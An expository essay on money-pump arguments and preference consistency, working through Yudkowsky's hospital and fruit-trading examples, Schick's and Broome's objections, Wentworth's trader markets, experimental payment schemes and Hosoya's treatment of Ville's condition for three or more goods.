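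Yudkowsky also considers an option that saves fifteen lives for $5 million when Robert has only $4 million left, so Robert instead saves eight lives for $4 million. This is the best he can do, but no single cut-off fits both choices, because he has passed up lives at about $333,000 each and paid $500,000 each for others. If he could have bought four-fifths of the larger option, he would have saved twelve lives. Yudkowsky therefore limits the claim to options that are small enough compared with the budget.

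### The same administrator with a different budget

Even when a single cut-off fits, its value depends on how much money Robert has. Yudkowsky lists three of Robert's options. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100 lives, or $100 per life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, or about $33,333 per life. A liver transplant for a five-year-old boy costs $1 million and saves one. If these were his only options, his choices would depend on his budget as follows.

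| Budget | What Robert funds | Lives saved | Cut-off per life that fits his choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | training | 100 | between $100 and $33,333 |
| $110,000 | training and the machine | 103 | between $33,333 and $1,000,000 |
| $1,110,000 | all three | 104 | $1,000,000 or more |

In every row, Robert cares only about how many lives are saved. With a larger budget, he pays more to save each additional life because he has already paid for the cheapest ways to do so, and only more expensive ones are left. An observer who saw only his spending might wrongly conclude that he had come to value lives more highly.

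The changes are sudden because the options are large. With $109,999, Robert would still fund only the training, and $99,999 would be left over. If he had many small options instead, he would spend almost everything, and his cut-off would rise gradually with his budget.

Robert can also have a cut-off in dollars without wanting dollars. Yudkowsky assumes that he does not care about money at all, and explains the price as an opportunity cost, since a dollar spent on one patient can't be spent on another. Robert doesn't need to have a number in mind either. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are none in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe him equally well.

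Koopmans makes the same point by separating "final" goods, which people want, from "primary" goods, which are only inputs in limited supply. Final goods always have positive prices, but a primary good has a price of zero if some of it is left over. For Robert, lives are the final good and dollars are a primary good. If he had $100 million and only the three options above, he would fund all of them and have almost $99 million left. An extra dollar would save nobody, and his choices would not set an upper limit on his price per life.

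Even for people who want money, its value can change with how much they have. Yudkowsky gives the example of choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. He advises taking the gamble only if the additional $4 million would improve someone's life by at least one-ninth as much as the first million. For someone with few uses for money beyond the first million, it might not. The same person could pay far more for a painting after winning $5 million than before without contradicting themselves.

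The argument about a single budget also applies to an administrator who does not value all lives equally. Yudkowsky imagines that Robert gives up saving eight old people to save two children, and elsewhere gives up saving one child to save two old people. If he makes the second choice twice, he saves as many children as he would by reversing all three decisions, but four fewer old people.

Robert's exchange rate between children and old people can still change with how many of each he saves. He might want a balance between the groups, so that his utility is children saved × old people saved. If his plan for the year saves twenty children and a hundred old people, one child is worth five old people at the margin. If next year's plan saves fifty children and a hundred old people, one child is worth two. Either rate is acceptable, provided he applies it to all the small decisions within that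 year's budget, in every department of the hospital.

### Offers that nobody foresaw

The single-price result assumes that the agent knows all the offers before choosing. Suppose Alice has eight apples and one orange, her utility is apples × oranges, and she hears about her two offers one at a time, each for a whole orange. The first is an orange for three apples. She accepts, which takes her to (5,2) and raises her utility from 8 to 10. Then someone unexpectedly offers her another orange for two apples. She refuses, because (3,3) has a utility of only 9.

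Alice bought an orange for three apples and then refused one for two. No fixed value for an orange fits both choices. In hindsight, her choices were dominated, because refusing the first offer and accepting the second would have taken her to (6,2), with one more apple than she has now. She would have done this had she known both offers in advance.

But both of Alice's choices were reasonable given what she knew. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson says that exploitation is evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows the whole sequence of offers in advance. Someone who loses to a better-informed trader may have reasoned well. He also mentions Briggs's suggestion that the exploiter may know more than the agent, as long as the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. Alice did not know about the second offer and had no reason to expect it, so her case meets neither condition.

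Gustafsson calls an agent "myopic" if they judge each choice as if it were the last. Myopia is a fault if the agent knows which choices are coming. If Alice knew about both offers and still bought the first orange, she would give up an apple needlessly. If she doesn't know that another offer is coming, looking ahead can't help her.

Between these extremes, she may think that a cheaper offer might arrive. Buying now gives her a utility of 10. Waiting gives her 12 if the cheaper offer arrives and 8 if it does not. If she maximises expected utility, she should wait when the chance of the cheaper offer is above 50%. If she instead maximises the expected logarithm of her utility, she is more cautious and should wait only when the chance is above about 55%. Her choices between certain bundles would be the same either way, so the two scales differ only in the attitude to risk they represent.

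An observer therefore cannot tell from a list of accepted and refused prices whether Alice has made a mistake. The observer also needs to know what she held at each point and when she learned of each offer. If she knew both offers were open when she bought the first orange, giving three apples instead of two was a mistake. If the second offer came as a surprise, a person with stable tastes would produce the same record of prices.

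The Alice in Yudkowsky's example, who ended with five apples and one orange, cannot blame her loss on failing to foresee the offers. Someone who judges each offer as it arrives, using a single utility function, accepts only trades that leave her utility at least as high as before. She may miss a better deal, but whatever the offers and their order, she cannot end up with fewer apples than she started with and no more oranges.

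## What counts as returning to the same position

That guarantee holds only while nothing except trade changes what she has. If a neighbour gives her fruit between two trades, or she eats some, the record of her trades can look just like a losing cycle even though her tastes are stable. An observer can make the same mistake by combining prices from different days. Distinguishing such records from real money pumps requires an exact definition of returning to the same position.

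Write each trade as a list of changes, one per good, with a minus sign for what the agent gives up. Buying an orange for three apples is then (−3, +1). A sequence of trades is a closed cycle when

- nothing but the trades has changed the agent's holdings,
- the changes add up to zero or less for every good, and
- everything else that affects which trades the agent accepts is as it was at the start.

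A closed cycle is a money pump if the agent accepts every trade and the trades add up to a net loss of at least one good. The loss can come from a fee rather than from the swaps themselves. The blog post *Money pumping* explains that if the agent finds every swap acceptable and at least one attractive, the trader can charge a little for the attractive one. *Money-Pump Arguments* counts paying any amount for something the agent could have kept for free as a sign of irrationality.

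The third condition covers things that a list of goods would not show. A shopper who trades three apples for a melon, finds that it is unripe and trades it away for one apple has two fewer apples than she started with. But she also now knows about the melon, so she would not give three apples for it again. The time of day can also matter, and the economist Vilfredo Pareto considered a case where the order in which someone consumes their goods matters.

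### A test in five steps

Given a record of trades, an observer can look for a money pump as follows.

1. Write down what the agent held before each offer.
2. List everything that entered or left by another route, such as wages, gifts, meals and thefts. Either choose a stretch of the record without any, or keep them in a separate column.
3. Judge each acceptance by what the agent held at that moment.
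4. Add up the trades alone.
5. Ask whether the trader could go round again with the goods he now has, without anyone adding more.

Yudkowsky's example is a real losing cycle. Alice's trades, written as (apples, oranges), were (−8, +2), (+2, −1) and (+3, −1), which add up to (−3, 0), and her holdings changed in no other way. The trader has his two oranges back and three more apples. He could offer the oranges again at once, but Alice no longer has eight apples to give for them, so he would have to make smaller offers or find someone else with eight apples and one orange.

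The fifth step rules out some schemes in which the agent pays for something it could have had for free. Gustafsson discusses one that uses the professor with circular preferences. The offers ensure that the professor pays an avoidable fee for whichever contract he ends up with, but the dean can't predict which contract that will be. If the professor starts with the full professorship and ends with the assistant post, the dean has had to supply an assistant post to collect the fee, and the professor prefers his new post, even after paying the fee, to his old one. Gustafsson finds this less profitable for the dean and less clearly irrational in the professor.

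He also gives a reason not to treat every missed gain as a fault. Suppose you get an endless series of offers, each of which adds to your money, but if you never stop accepting them, you must return everything and pay a fee. Wherever you stop, accepting one more offer would have been better. So anyone with ordinary preferences must pass up a sure gain, but can still avoid a loss by stopping.

### Rates measured at different holdings

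Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a woman's exchange rates between three fruits are consistent, and measures one rate on each of three days. Her utility is apples × oranges × plums, so the rate between any two fruits is the ratio of the amounts she has. On Monday she has eight apples, four oranges and four plums, and an orange is worth two apples to her. On Tuesday she has four apples, eight oranges and four plums, and a plum is worth two oranges. On Wednesday she has four of each, and a plum is worth one apple, rather than the four apples that the first two rates would suggest.

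A full set of measurements shows why a trader can't use these figures to gain three apples from her. His plan would be to sell her two oranges for four apples, sell her a plum for the two oranges, and buy the plum back for one apple.

| Holdings (apples, oranges, plums) | Apples per orange | Oranges per plum | Apples per plum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8,4,4) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (4,8,4) | ½ | 2 | 1 |
| (4,4,4) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

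In every row, the first two rates multiply to give the third, so she is consistent on each of the three days. The researcher took one figure from each row.

The holdings also show that trade alone did not produce the changes over the three days. Her utility was 128 on Monday and Tuesday, and she could have got from one day's holdings to the other's by swapping four apples for four oranges. On Wednesday her utility was 64. She may have eaten four oranges, but she would not have accepted any sequence of trades from Tuesday's holdings to Wednesday's, because she would have had to give up those oranges for nothing.

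Combining rates measured on different days can also hide an inconsistency. The fruit seller who valued an orange at two apples, an apple at two plums, and an orange at only three plums could lose fruit by trading at those rates. If a researcher measured the last rate on a day when the seller was short of oranges, the seller might value an orange at four plums, and the three rates would look consistent.

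The remedy is to measure all the rates at the same holdings. Where that is impossible, a researcher can try to correct for the differences. If the woman's utility is apples × oranges × plums, dividing each measured rate by the ratio of her holdings gives the correct value of 1 on all three days. But this correction requires already knowing the form of her utility function. This difficulty arises constantly with purchase records, because a shopper's income changes between observations.

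### A gift between two trades

Suppose Alice's utility is apples × oranges, and she has eight apples and one orange. She buys an orange for three apples. A neighbour then gives her six oranges, and she sells an orange for one apple.

| Event | Holdings (apples, oranges) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (8,1) | 8 |
| Buys an orange for three apples | (5,2) | 10 |
| Receives six oranges | (5,8) | 40 |
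| Sells an orange for one apple | (6,7) | 42 |

Both trades raised Alice's utility, but they add up to (−2, 0), and the trader has gained two apples. Had Alice refused both offers, she would have eight apples and seven oranges, which dominates what she has.

The gift explains the difference between the two prices. If it had come first, she would have considered both offers at (8,7). There she would pay at most one apple for another orange and would want at least one and a third apples to give one up, so she would have refused both offers. She would also have refused both if she had known the gift was coming. Her loss comes from a lack of information, as it did with the cheaper orange she didn't foresee.

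The trader can't carry on. With six apples and seven oranges, she would pay at most three-quarters of an apple for another orange. She would pay three apples for an orange again only if he first got her back to having few oranges, and to leave her with just one, he would have to give her 36 apples for the other six. If he looked for a new customer with eight apples and one orange, someone would have to supply six more oranges, and if he supplied them himself, he would be giving six oranges for two apples.

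A regular gift makes the case harder. Suppose six oranges arrive every afternoon, and every night she eats six oranges and picks two apples from her tree, so she wakes with (8,1) again. The trader can then gain two apples a day indefinitely, though each round still draws on fruit from outside. If she only cares about what she has in the evening, she should learn to refuse the morning offer, since she now knows about the delivery. But she may want a second orange at breakfast. In that case, an orange at breakfast is a different good from an orange at supper, and she gives up two apples to have it early.

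### Fixed holdings in experiments

Measuring several exchange rates at one set of holdings is difficult because each completed trade changes what the subject has. An experimenter can limit this change by keeping the trades small. For example, suppose a woman has four apples and four oranges, and her utility is apples × oranges. If she buys a whole orange for the most she would pay, her marginal rate falls from 1 apple per orange to 0.64. If she buys a hundredth of an orange on the same terms, it falls only to 0.995. However, small stakes also give her little reason to think carefully.

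The experimenter could instead reset the subject's holdings before each question, returning the apples and taking back the orange. But if he reverses every trade, her answers don't affect what she ends up with. The usual solution is to ask all the questions, then draw one at random and carry out only that answer. Since only one trade can take place, every answer concerns a trade from her original holdings.

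An overview from Ohio State University shows that if subjects receive everything they choose, their choices can misstate their preferences between single items. In one example, a subject chooses between an apple and a left shoe, and then between a banana and a right shoe. One shoe is useless on its own, so almost anyone would prefer the fruit each time. But a clever subject who will receive both choices will pick the two shoes. Similarly, someone who dislikes risk may repeatedly choose a risky stock over a safe treasury bill, because several stocks together can be fairly safe.

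When only one answer counts, she can receive at most one shoe. Suppose a coin decides which of the two questions counts. Choosing the apple and the right shoe then gives her the same thing as choosing the apple and the banana if the first question counts, and something worse if the second does. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, assume only that subjects avoid sets of answers that are dominated in this way. They prove that, under this assumption, paying for one random question is essentially the only scheme that always makes honest answers best. Paying for every question also makes honest answers best if, roughly, the things a subject would choose one at a time also make the best combination. That assumption rules out cases like the shoes.

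If the experimenter does pay for everything, he needs to know whether his subjects add up their winnings as they go. Suppose Alice starts with (8,1) and he twice offers her an orange for three apples. If she keeps track, she accepts the first offer, which takes her to (5,2), and refuses the second, because (2,3) would reduce her utility from 10 to 6. An experimenter who thought she was answering both times from (8,1) might call her inconsistent for accepting an offer and then refusing the same one.

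If she doesn't keep track, she accepts twice and ends with two apples and three oranges, which lowers her utility from 8 to 6. An experimenter who assumed she was keeping track would wrongly conclude that at (5,2) she was willing to give up three apples for an orange, when she would give up at most one and two-thirds. If only one randomly chosen trade is carried out, she can accept both offers and leave with (5,2).

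Subjects may not treat the questions separately even with random payment. Earlier tests of random payment had given mixed results, and Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions*, ran two experiments to find out why. Subjects' answers sometimes failed to match their preferences when the choices were shown together in a list, but not when they were shown separately. So the layout of the questions can matter as much as the payment rule.

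Random payment can show that someone's exchange rates at one set of holdings are inconsistent, but it can't take them through a losing cycle of trades, because only one trade takes place. To see whether people would actually give their goods away, an experimenter has to let the trades accumulate.

### Ownership inside a market

When the agent is a group, its total holdings may not be enough to predict which offers it will accept. Soares illustrates this point of Wentworth's with a market of two traders, Alice and Bob, who own peppers and mushrooms. Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms, which we can represent with utilities of peppers² × mushrooms for Alice and peppers × mushrooms² for Bob.

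| | Alice | Bob | Value of a mushroom to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First market | 80 peppers, 60 mushrooms | 10 peppers, 30 mushrooms | ⅔ of a pepper |
| Second market | 30 peppers, 10 mushrooms | 60 peppers, 80 mushrooms | 1½ peppers |

Both markets contain ninety peppers and ninety mushrooms. In each market, Alice's marginal rate equals Bob's, so they have no reason to trade with each other. An outsider now offers ten peppers for ten mushrooms. In the first market, Alice accepts, because her utility rises from 384,000 to 405,000. In the second, Bob refuses, because his utility would fall from 384,000 to 343,000. Alice also refuses, because she would have no mushrooms left. Splitting the trade between them would not help, because both value a mushroom more than a pepper.

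The ownership of the goods is a hidden state, meaning a fact inside the system that affects its choices but doesn't show in its totals. The market starts with ninety peppers and ninety mushrooms in both cases, but in the first it would sell a mushroom for one pepper, and in the second it would buy one for 1.4. Someone who saw only the totals might therefore think that the market could be pumped. To get from the first case to the second, though, Alice would have to give up fifty peppers and fifty mushrooms for nothing. She would never agree to that, so the outsider would need something like a tax or a theft to move the goods, and another to move them back.

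*Why Not Subagents?*, a later post by Wentworth, recalls his argument that nobody can exploit a market of utility-maximising traders, although the market itself does not maximise a utility function. It is easy to prove that Alice and Bob can't be exploited if they have already made every trade with each other that would benefit both. They accept only offers that leave neither of them worse off. Suppose a series of such offers reduced their total of one good without increasing their total of the other. Then they could have divided the smaller total between them at the start so that neither was worse off, and shared out the remainder so that both were better off. This contradicts the assumption that they had already made every trade that would benefit both.

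If Alice and Bob have not finished trading with each other, an outsider can profit from them without making either worse off by their own standards. Suppose each has 45 peppers and 45 mushrooms, and a mushroom is worth half a pepper to Alice and two peppers to Bob. The outsider buys ten mushrooms from Alice for eight peppers and sells them to Bob for twelve. Together, Alice and Bob now have four fewer peppers and the same number of mushrooms, yet Alice's utility has risen from 91,125 to 98,315 and Bob's from 91,125 to 99,825.

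Like Yudkowsky's Alice, the group ends up with less of one good and the same amount of the other. But the goods have changed hands, so the group is not back in its original state, and both traders would refuse the same offers a second time. The outsider has earned a middleman's fee. Alice and Bob could have avoided it by trading directly, so as a group they passed up a gain.

### Schick's objection

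Money-pump arguments assume that the victim will accept the last trade in the circle as readily as the first. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that he may not. The professor who pays $20 for each of three swaps seems to value each at $20 or more. But these values can't simply be added, because the three swaps together return him to his original contract and so are worth nothing to him. By the time the dean makes the third offer, the professor may see this and decline.

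Betting arguments raise the same issue. Someone might be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. Buying both guarantees a loss of 20 cents. One objection is that a person might want either ticket without wanting both. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt traces this objection to Kyburg in 1978 and notes that it is prominent in Schick's paper. Armendt thinks the betting argument is still worth more than most of its critics allow.

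Schick is right that the value of two things together need not equal the sum of their separate values. If Alice has eight apples and one orange, and her utility is apples × oranges, she would give up to four apples for one more orange, but only up to five and a third for two. Shoes are the opposite case, since a pair is worth far more than two odd ones.

An agent with a utility function is still safe, because changes in utility add up, so a series of trades that each leave her no worse off cannot end in a loss. The professor has no utility function, since he counts each swap as an improvement.

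For small trades, the prices very nearly add up, because each trade hardly changes what the agent holds. If the inconsistent fruit seller's choices depend only on his holdings, he will accept the third swap of his losing circle as readily as he would have at the start. To decline it, he has to consider the trades he has already made or the ones he expects.

Looking ahead stops the ordinary money pump, as it would for a professor who knew all the offers in advance. In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person who foresees three such swaps at a penny each makes only the first, so she pays only for something she wanted.

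A trader can avoid this by asking for the money first, as the dean did when he charged the professor to leave the full professorship in place. This also answers Schick, because the professor has made no earlier trades whose values might fail to add up. He compares only his present contract, less a small fee, with the associate contract he expects to end up with if he refuses.

In an older money pump for people who look ahead, the trader repeats offers that the victim refuses, making up to three offers in all. It works only if the victim trusts himself to choose rationally even after he has made a mistake, which is a strong assumption. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz removed this assumption in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In their version, the victim's payment ends the sequence, so he only has to expect to be rational at points he can reach without making a mistake.

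The loss can become large. Gustafsson describes a longer series of offers in which the victim pays over $1,000,000 to keep what he has, if adding a small sum, such as a penny, to every option doesn't change his preferences among them.

### Past trades as part of the state

The professor might also say in his defence that he prefers the full professorship to the associate post, but does not prefer a full professorship for which he has needlessly paid. Similarly, the diner could say that the mushroom slice at the end of the pizza cycle differs from the one at the start because it came after three swaps and the loss of a penny. If so, the diner hasn't returned to the starting state. The same reply would work against every money pump, because nobody who has traded can return to never having traded.

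Yet what happened earlier, or what else was on offer, sometimes matters. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) retells an example of Amartya Sen's in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and the host keeps the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the other choice is a big one. If we describe the options only by the fruit taken, these choices form a circle. They make sense once we distinguish taking a big apple from taking the bigger of two apples and leaving the host the smaller. A trader who met the guest alone in the street could not exploit these choices, because there would be no host to offend.

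A person can also return to the same place without completing a cycle. A critical blog post, *On Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who pays a dollar to go from one city to another and a dollar to go back, and repeats this a thousand times. They are wasting their money if they want to be in a particular city, but if they want to travel, they have got what they paid for. In the five-step test, the journeys belong in the sum as a good the traveller received.

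The philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, as Mamou presents it, tests how far such explanations can go. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he doesn't want to look like a coward. If staying at home when he could have gone to Rome differs from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, Maurice has four options, and he can rank them without a circle:

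home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

Broome worries that anyone could do this with any preferences. If every difference in circumstances can count, the rule against circular preferences forbids nothing. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

Broome suggests two solutions. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could describe outcomes as finely as we like, but require people to be indifferent between any two that do not differ in such a way. If there is no good reason to care which alternative Maurice turned down, both rules make his preferences circular again, because the first gives him only one option of staying at home and the second gives him two that he must rank equally.

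Either rule requires a judgement about what is worth caring about. Many decision theorists would rather avoid that. They follow Hume in holding that any single preference is acceptable, and that reason only requires preferences to fit together. Broome concludes that they can't keep this position, because requiring preferences to fit together rules nothing out unless there is some limit on what people may care about. Mamou disagrees. He thinks decision theory assumes that the description of a choice captures what matters to the agent, and that whether a description is legitimate is a separate question that needs its own theory.

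The philosopher James Dreier proposed a test that leaves the judgement to Maurice. We ask him whether he goes mountaineering because he cares about how it compares with staying at home, or whether he hadn't noticed that his choices form a circle. One sign that he cares would be that he prefers staying at home, when the alternative was Rome, to mountaineering. Mamou objects that this comparison can mislead. He invents Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason: visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She might not rank the options as Dreier's test requires, yet her reason seems as good as Maurice's.

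Gustafsson adopts a rule close to Broome's first one, on which two outcomes count as the same exactly when reason requires everyone to be indifferent between them. He prefers this to Broome's wording because some outcomes may be so unlike each other that reason requires us to neither prefer one nor be indifferent. Gustafsson's rule treats such outcomes as different, whereas Broome's would treat them as the same.

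Gustafsson then argues that a history of bad trades is not the kind of difference that can count. When the dean makes his last offer, the professor can no longer have his original contract for free. What he has already paid is a sunk cost, so he only has to decide which of the remaining options he prefers. If he turned down a contract he likes better merely because accepting it would complete a losing circle, he would be basing his choice on a sunk cost. Gustafsson also calls the whole sequence irrational, and he sees no contradiction in this, because it is a mistake to pay for something one could have kept for free, even if paying may be reasonable once that option is gone.

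Likewise, if the professor resolved at the start to refuse every offer, that resolution gives him no reason to refuse an offer he now prefers to accept. He could protect himself by changing his preferences to match his plan, but Gustafsson counts that as a success for the argument, because the professor has had to give up the preferences it was aimed at.

A mother who has one treat and two children may not mind which of them gets it, but still prefer tossing a coin to choosing. If the coin comes up heads for Abigail, she then wants Abigail to have the treat, although she was indifferent before the toss. The economist Mark Machina used this example to argue that it can be rational to take account of possibilities that are no longer open. Gustafsson replies that getting a treat fairly and getting it through favouritism are different outcomes, and that the mother has good reason to care about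 the difference.

His reasoning relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this principle on the grounds that agents do better in some decision problems if they also consider branches that are no longer open to them. Anyone who agrees can let the past affect a choice without committing the sunk cost fallacy.

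Cubitt and Sugden prove in *On Money Pumps* (2001) that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency conditions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Such behaviour can even meet their further requirement that, roughly, the agent should take the gains available to it. So a failed attempt to pump someone does not prove that their preferences were consistent.

These disputes matter less for predicting whether a trader will profit. If a diner remembers the lost penny but still takes every swap, they are in the same state as before for the waiter's purposes. If they are annoyed at having paid and refuse to pay again, they are in a new state and the waiter's profit stops at a penny, whether or not annoyance is a good reason to refuse. The description of the state should therefore include the past when the past changes what the agent accepts, which an observer can check by repeating the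 offers.

To judge whether the diner is rational, we need to know something about what the diner wants. Schwarz allows people to care about anything, including fairness and risk, and accepts that his theory then rules out no behaviour by itself. He does not think this makes the theory empty, because we often have good evidence about people's aims, such as that players in the world chess championship want to win their games. Similarly, if a diner has never shown any interest in the history of a pizza except when explaining away a lost penny, we have little reason to think it matters to them.

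## Three or more goods: consistent at every moment, yet open to loss

Suppose a baker's choices depend only on the fruit he currently has. He always values an orange at one plum, and he values an apple at as many plums as he has oranges. When he has two oranges, for example, he values an apple at two plums, and therefore also at two oranges. His rates satisfy same-state consistency whatever he has, because each fruit has a single value in plums at any one moment. He would lose nothing in the circle of swaps that lost the fruit seller a quarter of his oranges.

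A trader can still take the baker's plums. The baker starts with one apple, one orange and ten plums, and makes four trades, each at his own rate.

| Trade | Apples | Oranges | Plums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Buys an orange for one plum | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Buys an apple for two plums | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Sells an orange for one plum | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Sells an apple for one plum | 1 | 1 | 9 |

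The baker now has as many oranges and apples as he started with, but one fewer plum. He bought an apple when he had two oranges and sold one when he had a single orange, by which time an apple was worth half as much to him. Only trade has changed his holdings, and his rates don't depend on how many plums he has, so the cycle is closed and the trader can repeat it. After eight rounds the baker has two plums left, too few to buy both an orange and an apple.

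The trader can make all four trades attractive by improving each price by 0.2 plums. The baker then pays 0.8 and 1.8 plums and receives 1.2 plums twice, so he still loses 0.2 plums per round.

### How the loss depends on the size of the trades

Suppose that, from the same start, the baker buys *x* oranges and then *y* apples, sells the oranges, and finally sells the apples. The oranges cost *x* plums and bring *x* back. The apples cost 1 + *x* plums each and bring back one plum each, so he loses

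*y*(1 + *x*) − *y* = *xy* plums.

| Oranges and apples bought (of each) | Plums paid | Plums lost | Share of payment lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.0201 | 0.0001 | 0.5% |

The fruit seller lost about a quarter of what he put in, however small the trades were, while the baker's percentage loss shrinks towards zero as the trades get smaller. An observer who examines the baker's rates at one set of holdings will therefore find nothing wrong, and has to look at how the rates change as the baker's holdings change.

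Trading in small amounts doesn't protect the baker, because the trader can repeat the round of trades more often. The baker loses one plum over a hundred rounds with a tenth of each fruit, the same as in a single round with whole fruit.

### Making the effects mutual

The baker's mistake is that oranges make apples more valuable to him, but apples don't make oranges more valuable. If his utility were instead apples × oranges + plums, an apple would still be worth as many plums as he has oranges, but an orange would now be worth as many plums as he has apples.

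On the same route, he buys an orange for one plum and an apple for two plums. He has two apples when he sells the orange, so he wants two plums for it instead of one. He then sells an apple for one plum. He has given up three plums and received three, and his utility has been 11 at every stage.

In general, when the values don't depend on how many plums he has, an extra orange must raise his value for an apple by exactly as much as an extra apple raises his value for an orange. If *A* and *O* are the values of an apple and an orange in plums, and *a* and *o* are the amounts he has,

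∂*A*/∂*o* = ∂*O*/∂*a*,

where ∂*A*/∂*o* is the rate at which *A* changes as he gets more oranges and everything else stays fixed. Under the baker's original rule, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Under the repaired rule, both are 1. Both could also be 0, if he valued an apple at a fixed number of plums, or both negative, if each fruit could replace the other.

McLaren (2016), in *Dynamic Model of the Individual Consumer*, describes this symmetry condition as a requirement that goods affect each other's value mutually. He finds it intuitive that if one good is a substitute for a second, the second is a substitute for the first. But the condition also requires the two effects to be equal in size. If an extra orange added one plum to the value of an apple, and an extra apple added only half a plum to the value of an orange, the effects would be mutual in the everyday sense, but the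 baker would still lose half a plum per round.

McLaren treats the marginal utility of money as constant, which keeps the formula short. If the agent's values also depend on how many plums it has, *p*, the formula needs an extra term on each side:

∂*A*/∂*o* − *O* × ∂*A*/∂*p* = ∂*O*/∂*a* − *A* × ∂*O*/∂*p*.

The extra terms account for the plums the agent gives up. It trades *O* plums for an orange, so both the added orange and the lost plums can change how much it values apples. The condition compares the total effects of trading for a little of each fruit when the agent gives up the most plums it would be willing to.

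Suppose a woman's utility is apples × plums + oranges. With two apples, she values an orange at half a plum and an apple at half the plums she has. A free orange would not change her value for apples, but a free apple would lower her value for oranges, so the short formula fails, though the full one holds. If she buys a small amount *e* of oranges, she pays *e*/2 plums, and her value for an apple falls by *e*/4. If she buys the same amount of apples, her value for an orange falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + *e*), also a fall of about *e*/4.

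Three goods need one such equation, which has to hold at every set of holdings. Ten goods need 36, one for each triangle used to check same-state consistency.

### Ville's condition

Hosoya describes an agent's rates with a function *g*. For any holdings *x*, *g*(*x*) lists the values the agent attaches to the goods. No value is negative, and at least one is above zero. Only the ratios between the values matter. For the baker, *g*(*x*) is (*o*, 1, 1), with the fruits in the order apples, oranges, plums. Hosoya assumes the values change smoothly as holdings change.

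A Ville curve, named after the French mathematician Jean Ville, is a path through holdings that ends where it started, even though every small step looks like an improvement by the values the agent has when taking it. Ville's condition is that no such path exists.

The baker violates the condition. At the trader's more generous prices, every part of the four trades looks like an improvement to him, yet he ends up a fifth of a plum short. If someone then gives him a fifth of a plum, that is also an improvement, and it returns him exactly to where he started.

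An agent whose values are the marginal utilities of a smooth utility function can't have a Ville curve, because its utility would rise all along the curve yet be the same at the end as at the start. Hosoya also proves the converse, so an agent satisfies Ville's condition exactly when its exchange rates come from some utility function.

His proof builds the function from the rates. To compare two bundles, you start at one and make a series of tiny neutral swaps, passing only through mixtures of the two, until you reach a scaled copy of the other. You then check whether that copy is larger or smaller than the real bundle. Scaled copies of a single reference basket can then serve as a measure of utility. This method ranks any two bundles, whatever the agent's rates, but the rankings are free of circles only if Ville's condition holds.

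The method ranks each bundle in the table of the baker's trades exactly as good as the next. But it also ranks his first bundle above his last, because the first has an extra plum and is otherwise the same. So he has circular preferences like those of the diner with the pizza, even though his exchange rates don't contradict each other at any single set of holdings.

### Why two goods are not enough for a losing cycle

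Suppose the baker had only apples and oranges. An apple would be worth as many oranges as he had, which is also the rate of someone whose utility is apples + ln(oranges). Nobody could lead that person through a losing cycle of trades, so nobody could do it to the baker either. Hosoya proves that every smooth rule for two goods satisfies Ville's condition.

A graph of apples against oranges shows why. The agent's exchange rate gives a slope at each point, and following the slopes produces indifference curves that never cross. Suda (2007), in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, writes the slopes as a differential equation, which has a solution whenever the rates are smooth. Each step that looks like an improvement takes the agent onto a higher indifference curve, so a series of such steps can't return to where it began.

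With three goods, we can picture the amounts of apples and oranges as a position on the floor, and the number of plums as a height above it. At each point, the agent's rates determine a small tilted tile of nearby bundles that it considers equally good. If the tiles fit together into smooth surfaces, these are indifference surfaces, and we can number them to get a utility function. The baker's tiles don't fit together this way. If he goes round the four corners of a square, staying on the tiles all the way, he finishes one plum below his starting point. If he goes the other way round, he finishes one plum above it.

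### How rare the rules that pass are

Hosoya proves that, with three or more goods, the rules satisfying Ville's condition are nowhere dense among all smooth rules. A set is nowhere dense if every region of the surrounding space contains a smaller region with no member of the set. For example, a line on a sheet of paper is nowhere dense because any circle on the paper, even one centred on the line, has room inside it for a smaller circle that misses the line.

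For exchange rates, this means that close to any rule that satisfies the condition is another that violates it, and every rule close enough to the second rule violates it too. Suppose an apple is worth as many plums as the baker has oranges, and an orange is worth *k* plums for each apple he has. On the four trades he pays *k* + 2 plums and receives 2*k* + 1, so he loses 1 − *k* and is safe only if *k* = 1. At *k* = 0.99 he loses a hundredth of a plum per round, and at *k* = 1.01 the trader can take the same amount by making the trades in reverse.

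The term does not measure probability, since some nowhere dense sets fill most of a line. Hosoya also compares volumes, which comes closer to measuring it. He arranges the two sides of the symmetry equations in a square table, the Antonelli matrix. This table has to be symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged. A table for two goods has a single entry, so it is always symmetric. With three or more goods, symmetric tables have zero volume among all tables of the same size, much as a line has zero area.

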